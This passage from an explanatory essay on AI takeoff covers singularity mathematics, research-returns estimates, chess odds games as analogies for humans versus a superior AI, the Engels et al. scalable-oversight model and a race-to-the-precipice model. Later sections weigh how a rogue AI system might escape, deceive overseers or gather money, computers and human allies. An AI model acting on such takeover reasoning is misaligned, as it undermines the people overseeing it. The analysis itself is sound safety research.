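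Suppose that no round of the loop can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce a new chip. Successive doublings of computer speed then take 24 months, 12, 6, 3, 3, 3 and so on. At the end of the fourth year, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and a year later they are 512 times as fast. Speed keeps multiplying by 16 every year after that, but this growth is exponential, so speed never becomes infinite.

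A singularity requires the rounds of improvement to shorten toward zero, and to do so quickly enough. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out how quickly. If the second generation of machines is twice as fast as the first, the third three times as fast and so on, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of the original time. The sum of these fractions grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If the speeds instead rise as 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the rounds add up to about 1.64 times the length of the first, so there is a singularity.

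Ord's theorem, from August 2026, makes this general. When A improves in separate rounds, it has a finite-time singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times of all the rounds, added together, come to a finite total.
2. The gains in A from all the rounds, added together, exceed every finite level.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, and finitely many finite gains cannot add up to infinity. If the second fails, A stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, each round multiplies A by 2^A, but the generation times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and there is no singularity. In another, the nth round adds only 1/n to A, but there is a singularity because the generation times, 1/n^1.01, shrink very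 slightly faster than in the first example.

The continuous equation dA/dt = kA^r assumes that feedback is instantaneous. With k = 1, r = 2 and A starting at 2, A becomes infinite after half a unit of time. If each round instead takes one full unit and adds A² to A, the sequence is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million, which grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every step. Ord concludes that a strong feedback loop normally produces this kind of growth, faster than exponential but without a singularity. The continuous equation can't produce it, because every exponent above 1 leads to a singularity.

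The length of a round of AI improvement depends on what is being improved. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades, designing a better way to train a model takes months, and rewriting the software that surrounds a finished model takes seconds. The shortest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of gains quickly if nothing else changes. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient in the past, so training runs could get shorter as software improves, which would let progress accelerate for a time. But a training run cut from three months to three days is still not close to zero, and Ord expects each kind of loop to reach some minimum length.

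He finds a sequence of phases plausible:

1. Human researchers improve AI at a steady exponential rate.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls towards machine speed, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
4. AI approaches some limit, such as the best that its hardware or training data allow, and the curve flattens.

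An intelligence explosion might stop far short of perfect intelligence, at the best that a silicon chip or a neural network can do, or earlier. The middle phases could be dangerous even without a singularity. If AI makes research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year brings a decade of progress at the previous pace.

### Estimates of the returns parameter

Researchers estimate the returns parameter, λ/β, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In Jones's model, the percentage growth rate of A is δL^λ A^(−β). If that rate has been steady, the rise in L^λ must have cancelled out the fall in A^(−β), which means β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of L. So λ/β is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour.

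Eth and Davidson apply this to several fields of computing. In image recognition, the computing power needed to run a system at a given level of accuracy fell to one eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. Across fields, they find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares their range of 1 to 4 with other published estimates. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a central estimate of 1.2, based on computer vision, and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) gives 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Ege Erdil and colleagues estimate 0.83 for computer chess.

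Most of these central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1, and the table above shows how differently a loop behaves at 0.8 and at 3. The inputs are also doubtful, because several estimates use the number of researchers to measure all research effort, even though the chips available for experiments have multiplied too. If those chips drove much of the progress, researchers contributed less than these estimates assume, and AI that adds only labour will achieve less than the ratio implies. Ho and Whitfill attribute the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models.

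Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count chips as well as people and arrive at returns of about 1, since software efficiency, staff and computing power have each roughly tripled every year. They then ask how much a better model would have to help with research for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They estimate that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. With returns of 1, those 4.5 points have to double research effort to produce the next doubling of efficiency, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

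The observed figure is lower, at about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude, over a period in which Anthropic's models gained about 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the gain. On these numbers, the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain its own acceleration. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and each extra point seems to help more than the last, so the latest value could be closer to 15%.

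### Whether computing power would hold research back

The equation L = CA models research as thought alone. AI researchers also need chips to run experiments, and a software intelligence explosion by definition adds no chips. If ideas accumulate faster than researchers can test them, each additional AI researcher will help less.

How much less depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily thought can replace experiments. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company minimizing its costs will use about σ% more computing power per researcher. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and extra researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing experiments carefully and running smaller ones. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips limits research effort however many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu (2025)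 argue in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that growth could then explode only if each advance made further percentage gains easier to find. If that were so, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves, which they find fairly implausible.

The ceiling on the speed-up may still be high. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, sets out the economists' argument with a σ of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress about 30 times faster, fitting a year's progress into twelve days. If chips and labour carry equal weight, the ceiling is 2 to the power σ/(1−σ), which is 32 for Davidson's value, 2 if σ is 0.5 and 512 if σ is 0.9. The value of σ therefore matters much more than whether chips and labour are called complements,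 since that term fits both a loop that barely starts and one that transforms AI before it stalls.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared changes in computing power per employee with changes in wages relative to the price of computing power. This gave a σ of 2.58, which makes chips and researchers strong substitutes. When they instead assumed that research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that experiments and researchers are perfect complements.

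The two results differ because one uses the price of computing power and the other uses the cost of an experiment near the size of the largest models. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like a switch to the cheaper input. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of a single experiment near their size rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies were spending a larger share of their budgets on something that was becoming more expensive, as buyers do when they have no substitute for it.

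Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the results. Taking account of the size of the largest models changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if raw computing power were what mattered. This counts in favour of the version with large experiments, but that version depends more heavily on weak data. Companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. In effect, they assumed that the number of large experiments never changed. The data set has only 27 observations, one for each company in each year.

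Much therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to be large. Eth and Davidson argue that better software lets the same chips run more experiments. This is true of experiments at a fixed level of ability, but if each experiment has to use a fixed share of the chips that train the largest models, better software doesn't increase the number those chips can run. Josephson's research in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* suggests that useful experiments do have to be large, because the algorithms that help large models most also need the most computing power to discover and check. Similarly, Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 and found that all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale.

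Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reading of that history, in which researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected ever more chips and looked for ways to use them. If the number of chips were fixed, researchers might look for and find different methods. Cunningham and colleagues propose that an AI company test this directly by randomly assigning some of its research teams extra staff, others extra computing power and others both. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest that companies ask research managers how much more progress they would make in each case.

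The fixed stock of chips is a simplification. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, these economic loops add to the software loop, so progress could sustain its own acceleration even if software alone could not sustain it. They expect the economic loops to be slower, because power stations, factories and data centres have to be built before the money affects research.

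### Why efficiency may be the tighter limit

The models above all treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore divides AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work AI gets out of each unit of computing power on those tasks.

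A software intelligence explosion needs both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with less and less compute, but research is held up by the tasks people still have to do. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so no new researchers are added while ideas keep getting harder to find. Efficiency and capability each have their own returns parameter, and in the long run the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates.

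For efficiency, Tadepalli compares growth of about 2.5-fold a year in what a given amount of computing power can do with growth of about 2.4-fold a year in research staff. The ratio of the logarithms of these two figures is 1.07, which means that doubling cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. This is barely more than the 2 times needed to keep up the pace of progress.

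For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. Judging by the lengths of METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. The remaining human work slows everything else, so in Tadepalli's central case, halving the human share raises the ceiling on research effort about sixfold. The resulting returns parameter for capability is 3.45.

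Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs across the published evidence. Returns to capability exceeded 1 in 85% of them, returns to efficiency in 56%, and both in 49%. Returns to efficiency were the lower of the two in 80%. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The results depend heavily on the rate at which AI becomes more efficient. Published estimates of that rate range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth had one.

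Efficiency is a likelier bottleneck than capability in Tadepalli's comparison, but the model leaves out computing power for experiments, which might be a tighter limit than either. The high figure for capability also relies on the simplifying assumption that an AI system can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. GPT-5's mixed record on tasks close to its horizon shows that this assumption is rough. METR's tasks are mostly software work with clear goals, so if the judgement needed to choose a research direction is harder for AI to learn, the human share will shrink more slowly than the model implies. Efficiency in this model also includes the quality of the work as well as its cost, so an AI system that chooses research directions better than any person counts as more efficient at that task, not more capable. Poor data on efficiency therefore leave open both how far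 AI's work could surpass human work and how cheap it could become.

### What a finite record cannot show

Even perfect measurements of the past would not reveal whether growth will explode, because Ord's conditions for a singularity concern the whole future of the process. A loop might have an exponent of 1.1 until efficiency has risen a thousandfold, and 1 after that. Its growth would accelerate through ten doublings and then become exponential. If the exponent were instead 0.9 for the first thousandfold gain and 1.1 afterwards, growth would slow through ten doublings and then accelerate towards a singularity. Extrapolating from the first ten doublings would wrongly predict a singularity in the first case and rule one out in the second.

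Growth rates can also keep rising without producing a singularity. Suppose an AI score grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the monthly rate keeps climbing by ten points. The score multiplies about 310-fold in the first year but remains finite at every later date. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before could reflect a single speed-up, a long acceleration or the beginning of an explosion. The choice of scale makes these harder to tell apart, since progress that is exponential on one scale can be linear on another.

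Cunningham and colleagues describe how a real acceleration could be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each responsible for half the cost, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress on that process may accelerate for a while, but even if its cost falls to nothing, the total cost only halves. Something similar happens when a process is already near its limit. A program that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues think such growth spurts are likely, because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of training than others. The biggest gains might come where a computer can check the results easily.

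Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against. He would also consider whether the exponent is rising or falling, and how quickly and how far the generation time can shrink. Outsiders have little information about generation times, so he suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report them, both for a model's initial training and for the reinforcement learning that follows.

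## Chess and other board games as models of intelligence

Ord's equations require a numerical measure of how good an AI system is, and chess has had one for decades. Machines overtook people at chess long ago, so writers also use the game to argue about whether a more intelligent opponent always wins.

### What an Elo rating measures

An Elo rating means something only in comparison with another one. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has the rating R_B, A's expected score against B is

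1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A lead of 100 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 64%, 200 points to 76%, and 400 points to 91%, which is odds of ten to one. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change none of these predictions, so a player rated 3,000 is not twice as good as one rated 1,500 in any useful sense.

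Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity. In the Bradley-Terry model, every player has a strength, and the odds that A beats B are A's strength divided by B's. A lead of 400 Elo points means ten times the strength. If a chess program gains 40 points a year for ten years, its Elo rating rises linearly while its strength grows exponentially, by 26% a year, and ends up ten times higher. Some papers describe progress in chess as merely linear, and Ord replies that the same results equally support calling it exponential.

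The choice of scale also affects the size of a jump. If that program gained 400 points in one release, the Elo graph would show ten years of progress at once. On a graph of strength, the same jump would equal about 44 years of progress if the latest year's rise were extended in a straight line. The scale does not affect whether growth reaches a finite-time singularity, because if a quantity passes every finite level by a certain date, so does its logarithm.

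### Odds games as a test of intelligence against resources

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared humanity fighting a superior AI to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. He argued that the details of the game hardly matter, because the amateur can't expect to win. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested what happens when the amateur starts with more pieces. The blogger had a FIDE (international chess federation) rating of about 1100, while Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs, had an estimated rating of 3549. By the Elo formula, the amateur's chance in an even game was about one in 1.3 million.

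When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. When it played without its two bishops, the results were about even over a handful of games. Against Stockfish without a rook, titotal took around 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. When Stockfish was missing only a knight, titotal never won. A missing rook hurts Stockfish less than the usual piece values suggest, because a rook spends the opening shut in a corner. By the time titotal's extra rook could join the game, Stockfish had often won back most of the material.

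titotal concluded that some imbalance of resources will always be too great for any intelligence to overcome. People who discovered a rogue AI system early might have an enormous advantage, since it would still depend on them for electricity and computers. titotal added that the experiment says very little about how large that advantage would need to be.

The value of extra pieces also depends on the skill of the player who has them. titotal quotes an estimate by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has worked on several chess programs, that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 Elo points when the weaker player is an international master, the title below grandmaster. It is worth perhaps 600 points among club players and about 50 among eight-year-olds, who give pieces away so often that one extra makes little difference. When titotal was a child, his father could beat him without a queen, but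 Stockfish couldn't do so when he was an adult. By analogy, humanity's advantage in resources would help little if people used it badly.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its developers first tried ordinary versions of its neural network in games that it started with pieces missing. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) describes how quickly these versions got worse as more pieces were removed. The network played as if missing bishops were still on the board. The developers then trained it further on knight-odds games, which it started without a knight, against a program that imitated strong human players. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the new version beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at knight odds, with 14 wins, two draws and two losses. Komodo, a rival program, had won three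 games, drawn eight and lost ten against grandmasters at the same odds.

Leela also did well against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players. According to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Nakamura drew a match at queen odds, lost 14–2 at knight odds and lost 9.5–4.5 at rook odds. But each player had only a few minutes per game, and people blunder when they are short of time, so the results were partly due to time pressure.

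A match organised from Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 removed much of that problem. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* records 31 games in which Leela played without a rook. The human players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, and prize money encouraged them to take the games seriously. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. It won 18, drew eight and lost five.

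Running the Elo formula backwards turns this into a performance rating, the rating at which a player would have expected exactly that score:

1. Eighteen wins and eight draws make 22 points out of 31, or 71%.
2. The odds are 22 to 9, or about 2.44 to 1.
3. The logarithm of 2.44 to base ten is 0.388, and 400 times that is 155 points.
4. The opponents' average rating was 2166, and 2166 + 155 = 2321.

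Leela without a rook performed slightly above the 2300 rating that FIDE requires for its FIDE Master title. This performance estimate is rough, because with 31 games luck could have moved it by about 100 points either way. It may also be too low, because 12 of the 17 players at rook odds were aged between 12 and 23, and young players are often better than their ratings.

If Leela's full strength is close to Stockfish's, playing without a rook lowered its performance rating by around 1,200 points. People also did better with more time to think. In blitz games at the same odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela's performance rating was 2909, almost 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Knight odds in slow games seem to be roughly fair for a strong grandmaster. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes a report that Benjamin led 4–3 with one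 game to play.

In a newer test, in March 2026, Leela gave up its queen in return for only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to achieve a winning score over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so Kaufman, who ran the challenge, gave players an extra second per move. Jeffery Xiong, who has a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, then won the prize with a score of 20–14. The runner-up lost 32–25, and no one else came close to an even score. Kaufman expected Leela's results to get noticeably worse with every extra minute on the clock.

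### Why Stockfish and Leela gave opposite lessons

Stockfish and Leela are both far stronger than any human in an even game, so that strength doesn't explain the difference between them at queen odds. An ordinary chess program searches for the move that does best against perfect replies. When it starts without a queen, every move loses against perfect replies, so the search does little to favor moves that are hard for the opponent to answer. The program may trade pieces and lose slowly.

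*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on the chess site Lichess, compares this to rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses randomly among the three options with equal probability can't be exploited, but wins no more often against someone who always plays rock than against anyone else. Exploiting a weak opponent requires guessing how they will go wrong, which usually carries some risk if the guess is mistaken.

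*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) separated the effect of such a guess from the effect of more calculation. Both versions of Leela in the experiment played at queen odds against the same fixed opponent.

| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, increasing the number of positions examined from 800 to 20,000 made the program play worse. It found the correct reply to each of its own traps and so abandoned them, even though the opponent might have fallen for them. Joshi's method, search-contempt, examines the opponent's replies normally up to a limit and then freezes how often it considers each one. If deeper search shows that one reply is much better than the rest, the program still allows for the opponent missing it, so extra calculation helps. Joshi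 reports that the change added another 150 Elo points against people online.

titotal's games therefore measured a program that was very good at something else. Using Stockfish to decide how large an advantage people need would have set the figure far too low. By the end of 2024, Leela at queen odds was performing at between 2000 and 2700 depending on the time limit, which would leave an 1100 player with very little chance. The broader claim still holds, since Ord also notes that even an optimal reasoner could lose an unbalanced game. But the size of the necessary imbalance depends on how well the stronger side has learned to exploit the weaker side's mistakes, and a test in which it hasn't learned this will understate the danger.

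People who beat these programs mostly do so by simplifying, which means exchanging pieces. At the start of a game at queen odds, the human has 39 points of material to the program's 30, by the usual count. If the players exchange all their bishops and knights, the human has 27 points to 18, and the advantage grows from 30% to 50%. The program also has fewer pieces left for setting traps. The five human wins in Jerusalem came from simplifying into winning endgames, and every winner scored at least 97% for accuracy on Lichess, which compares moves with Stockfish's. Some players lost with accuracies of 90–92%. Leela often steers towards blocked positions, where exchanges are hard to arrange. In the 2026 challenge, strong players often failed to win after their lead had shrunk to a single piece.

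With a large enough handicap, even a beginner can beat a strong chess engine by trading pieces to simplify the position. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess describes beating Leela, which was missing both bishops and both knights, after roughly nine attempts. Once few pieces remained, Leela had so few moves that the commenter could check each one for danger. Restricting an AI system's tools and permissions similarly leaves its overseer fewer possibilities to check, but the chess player, unlike the overseer, knows that the list is complete.

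The same post collects results from Lichess, which it says probably make Leela look stronger than it is. People who start winning consistently tend to stop or switch to a smaller handicap, while those who keep losing keep playing. Many opponents copy Leela's fast pace, and they may also resign early because the games are unrated and a rematch is always available. A single user played more than a thousand games at one handicap, which distorted the results for players of similar strength. By the author's guess, ratings estimated from these data are a couple of hundred points too high. The Leela project had recorded more than a million odds games by December 2025, but a larger sample doesn't remove a bias in who keeps playing. This makes the 31 games in Jerusalem more informative than their number suggests.

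### AlphaGo Zero and the speed of takeoff

Board games also entered the older argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson about fast takeoff. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without any human games. It started from the rules, played against itself, and passed the best human players after three days.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero supported his side of the debate with Hanson on several points. The program discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it, whereas Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge to matter more than a system's basic design. One laboratory built it from a fairly simple design, though Hanson had expected AI for any field to need many specialised components from many companies. Go programs also went from never seriously threatening a professional to being far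 beyond human players in about two years, with no self-improvement loop. Yudkowsky admitted that he wouldn't have predicted such rapid progress and had lost money betting against it.

He conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, but replied that people have the same rules and still took centuries to learn what the program learned in days. He added that if Hanson now thought the real world contained facts AI couldn't absorb quickly, Hanson should state that as an assumption and watch for evidence against it.

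Hanson replied that the issue was whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the whole economy. Computer science had produced many simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and he considered AlphaGo Zero another good one. But most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and he saw no reason to think AlphaGo Zero was the last tool anyone would need, or close to it. He therefore considered it weak evidence about general AI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that seeing big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance could change his mind.

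AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that machines don't need human knowledge in some fields, but the three days cover only one training run, which followed years of research by DeepMind. The program also learned from a great deal of experience. According to Joshi, a larger version trained on up to 29 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day almost 8,000 years. Training was quick largely because a computer can play Go very fast. That advantage would carry over to tasks a computer can simulate equally well, but to few others.

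Language models have since provided a better test of Hanson's view. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay some years later, wrote that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's early language models, in which one simple design with a great deal of computing power beat many specialised programs. This counts against Hanson's expectation that breadth would require complicated combinations of tools. But language models are closer to what Hanson described in another respect, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did not use.

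### Oversight as a game between unequal players

The Elo formula can also describe a contest between an AI system and another system that supervises it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models oversight this way. It gives each language model a general rating, taken from a website where people vote on which of two AI answers they prefer, and a separate rating for each game.

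The model describes skill at a game as a function of general skill, g, with two plateaus:

- Below a level g₁, game skill stays flat at a low value. A toddler who becomes slightly cleverer still loses every game of chess.
- Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, game skill rises in a straight line. The slope says how many points of game skill each point of general skill brings.
- Above g₂, game skill is flat again. Two players who have mastered noughts and crosses will always draw, however intelligent they are.

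Engels and colleagues first checked this shape on a game in which two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The winning method is to bring the count to 1, 6, 11 and 16. The researchers asked language models to write programs that played the game, and the results roughly followed the predicted curve. Once a model had found the method, greater general ability made no difference.

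A curve like this can make steady progress look like a threshold. Suppose that g₁ is 1,000, g₂ is 1,400 and the slope is 2, and that general skill rises by 100 points a year from 800. Game skill doesn't change for two years, then rises by 200 points a year for four years, then stops rising. Someone who watched only the game would see the system suddenly start to improve, even though its general skill had been rising at the same rate all along.

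The researchers then had models play four games that stand in for oversight. Mafia is a party game about identifying a player with a secret role. In Debate, a judge hears two opposing sides and decides which is right. Backdoor Code involves checking programs for hidden behaviour, and Wargames is a role-played story about an AI system that tries to escape from a company. The researchers used the fitted curves to calculate how well a chain of overseers would do, where a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted system for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance each would have a 51% chance overall.

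The same lead in general skill can affect an overseer's chances very differently depending on the task. For a gap of 400 points, the overseer's calculated success rate was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. If game skill equalled general skill, the weaker side would win a single contest about 9% of the time. Three of the games are near that figure, but the overseer does much better in Debate, where judges improved with general skill while the debaters' success stayed flat.

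These percentages come from a model and are not reliable estimates of the chance that real oversight would work. Engels and colleagues note that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out, and that debaters in real use might cooperate to mislead the judge. The ratings for general skill also partly reflect which answers people like. The model's structure is more useful, because it suggests designing oversight tasks so that extra ability helps the overseer more than the system it supervises.

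### Where the comparison with real AI goes wrong

*AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018) argued that Go has almost every property that makes a task easy for a machine to learn. It involves no chance, both players can see the whole board, and a computer can simulate and score games with little computation. The essay described the video game Dota 2, which lacks some of these properties, as far out of reach, but an OpenAI program beat the reigning world champions at it in April 2019. Lacking such a property therefore doesn't necessarily put a task out of reach for long. It does affect what one can conclude from chess or Go, and ignoring the differences between tasks can make AI look either too strong or too weak.

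Chess gives each player a single score, which can mislead even within chess. No one could have learned from Stockfish's rating that it was so much worse than Leela at playing without a queen. For AI research, a single score probably makes self-improvement look too easy, because a system with a high average could still be held back by lacking one essential skill. For dangerous uses, a single score can understate the risk, because a system with a modest average might be exceptionally good at breaking into computers, and that could be the only skill that mattered. A score can also rise without limit when the ability it measures does not. Ord points out that an infinite METR time horizon would mean only perfect reliability on the kind of tasks METR uses, and that such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

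Chess rules don't let a player unplug the opponent, so a chess analogy would overstate an AI system's chances early in a real conflict. But chess players also can't invent new pieces or persuade the opponent's pieces to change sides. titotal lists new technology, betrayal and a much wider choice of strategies among the things that favour the more intelligent side outside chess. If an AI system had already acquired money, its own computers and human allies, the analogy would understate its chances. Go is also an imperfect model for AI research, because a Go program has the same target from its first game to its last. An AI system doing research has to find out which problems are worth working on, and progress on one problem changes the next, so an analogy with Go would make its research look faster than it is likely to be.

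Both chess players have full information about the position. titotal could see that Stockfish was a queen down and plan accordingly, but people might not know that an AI system was working against them, or what resources it had. A reader of titotal's essay objected that the whole argument depends on catching a rogue system early, and that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence. Concealment can also help the weaker side, if people hide some of their monitoring from the system. On balance, chess probably makes the human position look better than it would be, because a large advantage in resources is of little use to people who don't know they need it. Go, however, exaggerates how much an AI system could achieve in research by thought alone, because every fact about a Go position is on the board, whereas many facts that a scientist needs can come only from experiments nobody has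 done yet.

Game programs can practise extensively because losing a game has no consequences, although the training can be expensive. Joshi puts the likely cost of training AlphaZero in the tens of millions of dollars. Experiments in AI research use scarce computer chips, and long experiments lengthen the generation time, so AlphaGo Zero's three days of training are a poor guide to the pace of research. They are a better guide to progress in programming, where a computer can try many solutions and discard the failures. In a conflict, an AI system may not be able to rehearse. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes an argument that people who test safeguards can fail and try again, while an AI system caught at its first attempt is much worse off afterwards. Leela could lose and keep practising, which makes it look more dangerous than an untested system would be. Human players could also lose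 and try again. titotal needed about 50 games to win once at rook odds, and Xiong had a losing record on his first day. If the first serious loss in a conflict is permanent, these results overstate people's chances.

A board game's result is clear as soon as the game ends, which gives a program a reliable signal to learn from, much like the checkable answers developers use to train models in mathematics and programming. Ord thinks that performance may level off where no such signal exists, so board games exaggerate likely progress in work whose value takes months or years to become clear. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* similarly argues that AI may not speed up safety research very much, because telling good research from research that merely looks good takes so much human labour. Loss of control is also harder to recognise than checkmate, because people who could no longer correct an AI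 system might not find out until they tried.

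## Race models, tabletop exercises and computer games about AI takeover

In a game about AI takeover, the designer decides where the threshold lies, how fast AI improves and how people lose control. These games include race models that take a few lines of algebra, tabletop exercises that bring officials and researchers together for an afternoon, and a browser game about paperclips. They differ a good deal in how much the designer's rules determine the result.

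### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI system:

1. Each team draws a capability, c, at random between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first and wins.
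4. The winner's system works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A working system is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. Teams don't care who wins if e is 0, while a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Suppose there are two teams, and µ and e are both 1. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01 and the other makes no change, the first team's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. A win is worth s, so the team gains 0.01 × s. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly riskier, so it also loses 0.005. Cutting safety therefore benefits the team when s is above 0.5, and adding safety benefits it when s is below 0.5. Both teams settle at 0.5,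 which is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is then 50%. If both had chosen complete safety, each would still have won half the time, with no risk of disaster.

With n teams, each team chooses a safety level of s = µ/(en), capped at 1. Five teams would choose 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80%. Cutting safety benefits a team as much as before but harms it less, since it expects to win only a fifth of the time. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk entirely. So does doubling µ, which makes ability matter more to the result and cutting corners matter less.

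Information can also make the race more dangerous. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and e is 1:

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, because its rival then couldn't overtake it even by abandoning all precautions. If the two teams are equally capable, neither takes any precautions.

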